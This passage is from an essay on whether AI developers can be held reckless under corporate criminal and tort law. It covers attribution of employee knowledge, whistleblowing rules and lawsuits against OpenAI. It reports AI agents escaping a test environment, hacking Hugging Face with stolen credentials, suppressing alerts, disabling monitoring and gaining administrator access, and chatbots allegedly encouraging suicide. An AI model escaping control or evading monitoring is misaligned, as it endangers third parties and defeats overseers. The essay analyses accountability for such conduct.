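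Magistrates fined Tesco £25, and the Lords quashed the conviction. The statute gave a company a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was another person's fault. The Lords held that the store manager counted as another person. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind of its own, so the law has to treat certain people's minds as the company's. Those people are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its work.

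Under this test, the evaluator, the engineer and the manager are too junior to count, and the chief executive didn't know anything was wrong. Even if the chief executive had known everything, that might not be enough to make the company guilty. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) describes a failed prosecution of Barclays over money it raised during the 2008 financial crisis. Prosecutors alleged that the bank's chief executive and finance chief had conspired with others to commit fraud. The courts had to assume this was true, but still refused to let the case against the bank proceed, because the board hadn't given the executives "entire autonomy" over the deal. (Everyone who stood trial was later acquitted.) By the same reasoning, a company might not be guilty if its chief executive hid a danger from a board that had to approve the launch.

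Parliament has since widened the test. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), section 250 of that Act extends this rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, notes that good compliance procedures are no defence. By May 2026 prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version, so nobody knows how junior a manager the rule can cover.

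The new rule lets courts consider more people's states of mind, but it doesn't let them combine one person's with another's. The manager in charge of monitoring might well be a senior manager, but prosecutors would still have to prove that she herself was reckless, and she thought the risk was one in 200,000.

The rule that makes a company guilty of a senior manager's offence would be more useful for an offence that doesn't require awareness of the risk. Chambers and Partners' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the example of gross negligence manslaughter by a senior manager responsible for safety. A jury might convict a manager who left the monitoring off all weekend without asking what was running, and the company would then be guilty too. Prosecutors could also use an older law on corporate manslaughter, which requires them to prove that senior management's arrangements were grossly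 deficient and caused a death. Either way, the company would be guilty of gross negligence rather than recklessness.

American federal law is broader, because any employee's crime can make the company liable. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the employee must have committed the crime in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the evaluator had also heard about the leak and the monitoring, and had kept quiet to protect the launch, she could have made the company guilty, however junior she was. But prosecutors must still find one employee who meets every element of the offence. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers can get around this rule by dividing up the work so that no single employee knows enough to be guilty.

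The Law Commission rejected both the American rule and an Australian one that can attribute fault to a company whose culture encouraged the offence, according to Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022). The law firm thought it reasonable to reject the American rule because that rule makes companies' guilt too easy to establish. But even the American rule is too narrow to cover the hospital deaths.

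### Adding up what employees know

When no single employee knew enough, American prosecutors have sometimes tried to prove a company's knowledge by combining what several employees knew. They rely mainly on the First Circuit's decision in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had a legal duty to report these withdrawals and didn't. McDonough and two head tellers went free, but the jury convicted the bank.

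The trial judge had told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeal judges called this instruction "not only proper but necessary". They reasoned that large companies divide their work into small pieces and shouldn't be able to plead innocence just because no single person had put the pieces together.

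Besides knowledge, a conviction required a wilful failure to report. The judge told jurors that they could find wilfulness if an employee had deliberately failed to report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". To assess the bank's indifference, they should consider how it had taught its staff the law, checked that they obeyed it, responded to warnings and followed its own policies. The First Circuit approved this instruction too, because courts had already held that indifference to a regulatory statute's requirements can make a violation wilful.

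There was also evidence against an individual. A teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues think the court relied on this head teller's conduct, which would make the decision much less radical than its reputation suggests. But the judges also said that staff had suspected McDonough of being a bookmaker and dodging the rules, and that not even asking whether his withdrawals were reportable could amount to flagrant indifference.

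Later judges have mostly been willing to combine employees' knowledge, but not their culpability. In *First Equity* (1988), a New York federal court held that a company doesn't have a culpable state of mind if none of its employees has one. In *LBS Bank* (1990), a Pennsylvania court accepted that a company knows what its employees collectively know, but said their intentions can't be combined in the same way.

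The D.C. Circuit (2010) was stricter in a civil fraud case against SAIC, a contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest from America's nuclear regulator. The trial judge had told jurors to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as one "collective pool of information". The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict because this instruction could have led jurors to find fraud where employees had only failed to communicate.

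In a case against the energy company PG&E, a judge let a grand jury consider how employees had together disregarded their duties on pipeline safety. But the judge told the trial jury that it could find PG&E's violations wilful only if a particular employee had acted wilfully. The Justice Department is now also moving away from these arguments. In June 2025, Matthew R. Galeotti, head of its Criminal Division, said that prosecutors of foreign bribery should concentrate on individuals' misconduct "rather than collective knowledge theories" (*Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*).

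The courts' caution seems right for recklessness. Combining what the employees knew gives the company knowledge of three facts, about the model, the leak and the monitoring. To be reckless, it must also have realised that these facts together made a disaster likely enough to worry about, and gone ahead regardless, but nobody there realised this. A company that had all the information it needed to recognise a danger but failed to do so fits the definition of negligence almost exactly.

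The instruction about indifference is more promising because it directs jurors to what the company did or failed to do over months or years. They don't have to pretend that separate people shared a thought.

### Treating the company as one defendant

The American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016). Jurors can't see into a human defendant's mind, so they infer what he knew and wanted from his behaviour and the circumstances. Diamantis proposes that they do much the same for a company as a whole, without first examining its employees one by one.

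If one person had watched the model break into computers, left the connection open, switched off the monitoring and kept to the launch date, we would conclude that they didn't care who got hurt, but only because they must have known all these facts at once. In the company's case, a faulty update and an unread email explain the same events just as well.

The method works better when the events repeat. If this is the company's third escape in a year, and each time it has postponed the repairs rather than the launch, a settled preference for launching on time is a much more likely explanation than a misunderstanding.

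Diamantis also wants the law to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own when the company controls the system and benefits from it, much as if the system were an employee. Slabe calls this an elegant repair but sees two practical problems. The rule would ignore how good the company's precautions were, and prosecutors might struggle to prove the pattern of harm from which a court could infer a state of mind.

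Slabe would create a new offence instead, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Using a system inside the company would count as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. No employee would need to have known anything, so it wouldn't matter how the company had divided the facts among its employees.

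A court would probably convict the hospital company under such a law. But because the model escaped during a test, a defence lawyer would argue that testing a system isn't the same as putting it to use. The company could also argue, as Tesco did, that it had an excellent system on paper and that the lapse was the manager's. Legislators would need to specify whether merely ordering managers to take precautions counts as taking them.

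Slabe describes the offence as one of negligence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. It would therefore be a good way to make companies careful, but a conviction wouldn't show that the company had been reckless. (California has since sued OpenAI over the July break-in.)

### Can a company care about anyone?

Theories that base blame on quality of will raise a harder problem. A company has no feelings, so it isn't obvious that it can have good will or be indifferent to anybody.

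The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, because they form judgments and goals and act on them fairly consistently. A group's judgment can differ from that of every member. Suppose the company's rule is to launch only if the model is safe, the environment is sealed and the monitoring is on. The evaluator, the engineer and the manager vote on each condition separately as a committee. Each knows about a different fault, so each condition passes by two votes to one and the committee approves the launch. If they had voted on whether all three conditions were met, all three would have voted no.

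The committee has reached a conclusion that none of its members believes. List and Pettit think that a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and controls which one it takes. The company meets these conditions fairly well, because it had the evidence in its own files and could have required someone to read it all before a launch.

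A company may be able to get the evidence without caring what it shows. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies can have states that function like human attitudes such as guilt and indignation, even if companies feel nothing. On their account, a company has the equivalent of guilt if it can recognise that it has fallen short of its own moral commitments and this moves it to make amends and change its behaviour.

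We can think of a company's regard for others in the same way. If a bad test result automatically postpones a launch, even when the sales team is furious, other people's safety has weight in the company's decisions. A company has very little regard for outsiders if its employees' warnings never change anything, however kind those employees are.

Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business, thinks this kind of talk is only a metaphor. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he argues that people are responsible for actions they bring about through their own intentions and their own bodies. A company has neither, because a person writes every email and presses every key. He also worries that blaming the company lets guilty people avoid responsibility.

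Velasquez is right that a company acts only through people. But suppose all three employees leave and equally careful people replace them. If the next dangerous finding would get stuck in the same place, the fault lies in how the company works, and examining anyone's intentions won't reveal it. Velasquez could reply that the people who set up these procedures are to blame. Often they are, but procedures also develop over years, through small changes by people who have since left and couldn't have known how those changes would combine.

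When no employee knows the whole risk, we can blame either the company or nobody. Pettit argues that if we blame nobody, people will have an incentive to organise themselves so that nobody is ever responsible. That is a strong reason to penalise companies, but a weaker reason to think they deserve blame, since some terrible things may be nobody's fault. A better reason comes from the functional account, on which a company that reliably gives outsiders' safety too little weight has the same fault that we blame in an indifferent person, whether or not the company feels anything.

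### Warnings that stop halfway

How a company handles bad news is good evidence of what it cares about. Arpaly's forgetful historian was probably not indifferent to her colleague, because she neglected her own affairs just as badly. Suppose, by contrast, that a company's chief executive hears within ten minutes if customers can't pay, while a report that the model attacks other computers waits three weeks in a shared folder. A general failure to pass on information wouldn't explain that delay, because the company has built a fast route for the news it cares about.

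Developers have good reasons for some of these barriers. A developer may restrict access to model weights to prevent theft, or to the results of pathogen tests because the results themselves are dangerous. But it can still tell the person who approves launches that a model has failed a serious test, without giving the details.

Executives who set up a barrier so that they can later say they didn't know are wilfully ignorant as individuals, and we can blame them without supposing that the company has a mind of its own. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a structure that keeps a company from learning the facts can help to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Nyquist and colleagues warn companies that prosecutors may treat such a structure as intentional.

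More often, somebody will have noticed a barrier that nobody planned. Suppose the board learns that in two of the company's last ten launches, a serious safety finding reached nobody who could act on it. The board then knows there is roughly a 20% chance of this happening again at the next launch, though it can't know what the finding will be. If it launches again without fixing the problem, it is knowingly taking a risk. Its members' minds count as the company's even under the strict English test, so the company can be reckless in the ordinary sense. How reckless it is depends on how dangerous the board thinks a missed finding could be.

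Employees can sometimes get around barriers to sharing information by reporting a danger through a separate channel, and lawmakers have begun to require such channels. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for reporting AI companies anonymously to its AI Office.

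The Californian law would help only a little in the hospital case. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which covers the evaluator but perhaps not an engineer who looks after servers. The danger they report must also be specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic, and someone who knows only a third of the facts may have no reason to think it is. A quarterly report to the directors would come too late for a launch on Monday, but directors who have read such a report can't claim that nobody at the top knew.

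Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies' own channels work. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, graded seven developers in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after press reports about agreements that restricted what former staff could say. Even if an unpublished policy is good, employees can't compare it with others before they join, and outsiders can't point out its gaps. Outsiders may not hear about accidents either. Slabe cites a *Lawfare* analysis that concluded that the new state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

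### What each person could have done

Individual employees can be to blame as well as the company. If the evaluator sent her finding to the right person, heard nothing and knew the launch was on Monday, she should have asked again. The engineer could have closed the connection, or at least found out what was running behind it. The manager could have stopped the tests until the monitoring worked.

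Each of them may say that the other safeguards should have been enough. That is a fair answer if they had good grounds for thinking that each of those safeguards had only a 1% chance of failing. But suppose they all knew that the company's last review had found one safeguard in ten broken. Each should then have seen a risk of 5% × 10% × 10%, or one in 2,000, which is a hundred times higher than with 1% failure rates. It is hard to justify taking even that risk with a hundred lives when a phone call would remove most of it. If they realised this and let the tests run anyway, they were reckless themselves, and under the American rule that could be enough to convict the company.

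The chief executive can truthfully say that nobody told him, but American law doesn't always accept this defense. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which the court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees without requiring that the officers had taken part or known. An officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. These convictions didn't depend on recklessness, but the reasoning behind them also applies to morality. The chief executive had the power to make all three employees meet before the launch, but he asked only about the date.

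After the deaths, the company will presumably investigate and write a report that brings together the three facts that the evaluator, the engineer and the manager knew separately. If the company then runs its next model in the same environment with the monitoring off, a prosecutor won't need to combine different employees' knowledge, because everyone who read the report will have known all three facts.

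## Has the law treated dangerous AI development as reckless?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

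California sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That sounds like an accusation of recklessness, but California can win both civil claims without proving that anyone at OpenAI was reckless.

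### What California alleges

According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. That isn't necessarily wrong. A carmaker may test a car without brakes on a closed track, as long as the fence can stop it. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but continued despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

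The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details. Without details, the number is hard to interpret, because a loss of control might be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one attacking a hospital. The dates also matter, because incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would help to show that it knew its environment leaked, while later ones bear on whether it should have kept testing. The complaint does describe some serious attacks discovered since July, including one on foreign government databases of health information and one in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

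OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that depart from its instructions.

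It may well be unfair to sue only one company, since Anthropic's models have also broken into outsiders' systems. But Pusateri's reply would be a poor defence to a charge of recklessness, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI presumably knew about it too.

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's water. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, so the state can use it to challenge what OpenAI said about its safety. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits. The judge could do this without deciding how much anyone at the company cared about outsiders.

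### Did OpenAI ignore the signs or miss them?

The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring a sign and missing one are very different faults. An engineer who read an alert that agents were using a stranger's servers, understood the danger and let the test continue to meet a deadline would be reckless. If nobody read the alert, the people who should have read it were at most negligent about its contents.

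The distinction is less clear if managers kept testing after learning that their staff missed most alerts. They would then have been in the same position as a board that launches again after learning that safety findings have been lost. Boone reports that the complaint also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Staff could not have ignored any alerts that were suppressed, so investigators would need to find out what OpenAI believed about its monitoring before July.

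California can win on nuisance without choosing between "ignored" and "missed", and it can't easily choose before it has seen OpenAI's internal records. Attorney General Rob Bonta was less cautious in public, accusing the company of "disregard for public safety", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which quotes the BBC. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show who disregarded public safety and that they did so consciously.

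### Could a training run be reckless endangerment?

The closest criminal offence is reckless endangerment. Under section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" somebody else in danger of death or serious injury. Nobody has to be hurt, so prosecutors wouldn't need to wait for a catastrophe. Many states have some version of this offence, but California, where several of the largest developers are based, has no general one.

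Suppose the invented company starts a training run knowing that training, testing and internal use carry a 1% chance of killing most people. The company is aware of a danger of death, and the words "may place" seem broad enough to cover people it could not identify. The prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the Code's definition of recklessness, including that the risk was substantial.

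There is a reasonable argument that a prosecutor could win a recklessness case against an AI developer. It is clearly dangerous to fire a gun into the air over a town, to flee the police with an unwilling passenger in the car, or to build a bridge with poor materials. A company that trains a powerful system without a reliable way of controlling it is also doing shoddy work on something lives depend on. If the system acts by itself, the company resembles the owner of a dangerous animal who hasn't mended the fence. The prosecutor could add that chatbots have allegedly already encouraged people to kill themselves or others. This argument might persuade judges and jurors if they accepted the dangers of AI as readily as those of guns.

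At present, many jurors wouldn't convict an AI developer of recklessness. Courts mostly recognise dangers that have already hurt people, and the defence would dispute every comparison. If prosecutors compared the company to a reckless bridge builder, the defence could reply that the builder departed from standards engineers worked out after earlier bridges fell down, whereas AI developers have no settled standards for containing a new model. The company could also point out that its competitors do the same thing, and that states such as California regulate the training of powerful models without forbidding it. A whole industry can be reckless, but jurors may still hesitate to convict a company for something its government openly allows.

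Disagreement about the probability of harm is another obstacle to conviction. A juror might find the expert witnesses equally convincing and think the run was equally likely to carry a 2% risk or almost none. The defence will say that she has a reasonable doubt about whether the risk was substantial. The prosecutor can reply that, given what she knows, the risk was the average of the two, or about 1%. Firing a revolver at a crowd is dangerous even when witnesses disagree about whether it was loaded. The prosecutor is right, but a juror who has been told to convict only if she is sure may side with the defence.

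Section 211.2 of the Code presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not he thought it was loaded. Legislators could write a similar presumption for AI. For example, they could presume danger when a company tests a model without monitoring after the model has already broken into other computers. The company could still try to rebut the presumption, but the prosecutor wouldn't have to start by proving the probability of harm.

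No American prosecutor appears to have charged a company with reckless endangerment over a training run. Even a conviction might achieve little, since the offence is a misdemeanour and the Code limits the sentence to a year in jail. A judge in a nuisance case can order a company to change its future conduct, which is more useful for preventing a catastrophe.

### Punitive damages and the suits over deaths

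Private plaintiffs have more reason than California to prove that a company was aware of the danger, because section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages, on top of compensation, for malice. Malice includes "despicable" conduct that a defendant carries on with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". This is close to recklessness, except that recklessness doesn't require the conduct to be despicable.

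The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. To recover punitive damages from a company, she must also connect the malice to an officer, a director or a managing agent. The section applies only after someone has been injured, so it doesn't cover a company that has only created a risk.

Several families say that chatbots have injured or killed their relatives. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The August 2025 complaint alleges that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Later suits make similar allegations. One, brought by First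 County Bank over a man who killed his mother, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

If Altman did overrule his safety staff, he can't say that nobody raised a concern. But what he consciously disregarded depends on what they told him. A warning that the model might encourage a suicidal teenager would be much stronger evidence of conscious disregard than a request for another week of testing, which shows only that the staff were uneasy. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. If its managers believed this, they may have been careless about risks the tests missed without consciously disregarding them.

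The leading suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, got past a motion to dismiss in 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with four related cases. A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't establish what the company knew. No jury appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer consciously disregarded a danger to its users.

Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of such verdicts could discourage selfish developers from investigating dangers. An investigation can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but it also creates proof that the developer knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Kip Viscusi's mock jurors were harsher on a company that had studied a precaution, which suggests that this fear is realistic. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators make them test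 their products. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts need to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

### Dynamite, tigers and AI

Some activities remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. If someone blasting dynamite hits you with rubble, or your neighbour's pet tiger bites you, you can recover compensation even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that the law should treat frontier AI similarly, and an essay in Tech Policy Press compares frontier AI to handling nuclear waste. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* proposed a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

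Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will take this step on their own. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them, and have refused to extend it to gun sellers. Under one influential summary of the law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, so the argument for strict liability will get weaker as more companies build powerful models. It is also hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software does.

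He also objects, more generally, that a company may hold back useful things if it has to pay for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. For instance, it might stop a chatbot from suggesting plausible diagnoses to doctors, because it would have to pay whenever a reasonable suggestion turned out to be wrong and a patient died. Under negligence law, it would pay only if it had been careless.

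Weil replies that negligence depends on whether a company left out some reasonable precaution, and there may be none against behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a mistake, because releasing the model at all can be negligent. He cites an English case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground and hit a woman, in which Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that argued it couldn't reduce such a risk would be inviting punitive damages. That seems right, since the developer would in effect be admitting that it knew about the danger, couldn't control it and released the model anyway.

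Neither rule works well when the harm is more than a company can pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can spend $10 million on safety and face a 1% risk, $50 million for 0.5%, or $200 million for 0.1%. Under strict liability, moving from the cheapest option to the safest would cost the developer another $190 million but reduce its own expected loss by only $45 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A selfish developer would therefore choose the cheapest option, even though the safest would reduce the expected damage by $1.8 billion.

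He argues that negligence law gives the developer a better incentive, because a developer that takes enough care might escape liability altogether. But on his figures, escaping liability is worth at most $50 million to a developer that would otherwise choose the cheapest option. That could persuade it to spend an extra $40 million on the middle option, if a court would accept that option as reasonable care, but not an extra $190 million on the best one. So his example supports regulation instead, which can require the best option in advance.

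Strict liability also has little to do with recklessness, because a careful blaster has to pay for the harm he causes even if he did nothing wrong. If legislators adopted the model law, a verdict against an AI company would show that its system caused the harm, but the plaintiff would have to prove separately that the company was to blame.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida has gone furthest toward treating an AI company as a criminal. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, after prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Prosecutors are considering whether the company could be guilty under a law that covers anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU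 shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible, and says it identified the suspect's account to police after the shooting and has cooperated since.

NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". According to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the state demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten harm, along with organisational charts and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. These records might show who received warnings and had the power to act on them.

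But recklessness probably wouldn't be enough for a conviction on this theory. To convict someone of helping with another person's crime, Florida prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant meant the crime to happen. It would be very surprising if anybody at OpenAI had wanted a shooting. Even an employee who knew that ChatGPT sometimes helped violent people, and didn't care, would not have had that intent.

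In September, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots commit crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Perhaps he suspects that existing law won't apply to OpenAI. At the end of that month, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the criminal inquiry as a search for possible charges, and Uthmeier doesn't appear to have announced any since.

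The Florida Attorney General's civil case comes closer to the subject of recklessness. Florida sued OpenAI in June for public nuisance and deceptive practices, and he wants to hold Altman personally liable for conduct that the complaint calls "reckless and willful". On September 28 the state asked the court to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). By then it was no longer relying only on chatbot conversations. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state also cited AI systems that had escaped their constraints and hacked into other people's servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. The claim that OpenAI sometimes didn't know helps to show that the company is dangerous, but it complicates a charge of recklessness, which depends on what the company knew.

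### From a break-in to a catastrophe

All these cases concern harm that has already happened or that the plaintiffs allege has happened. Most of the allegations are unproven, but OpenAI itself announced that its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. A leading developer's containment and monitoring can therefore both fail during the same test.

A failure like this is easier to judge than a gamble with most people's lives. Sealing the test environment properly would have deprived hardly anyone of a benefit such as a cure, so a court could condemn how OpenAI tested its models without considering whether it should have built them. A company with a perfectly sealed environment could still release a system that it believed had a 5% chance of killing most people. To judge that decision, we would have to weigh the danger against the benefits and ask whether the company had any right to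 impose it on others.

OpenAI might also win in court for reasons that have little to do with how much care it took. The Florida investigation may fail because nobody intended a shooting, and a California judge may decide that public nuisance law wasn't meant to cover an AI company's testing. Neither result would show that the company had given enough weight to other people's safety.

The facts that emerge from these cases can still affect how we judge later decisions. If a company has lost control of its agents 80 times, its managers have evidence about how well they can control the next, more capable model, and they should probably raise their estimate of the danger. The fact that nobody has died yet is not a good enough reason to leave that estimate unchanged.
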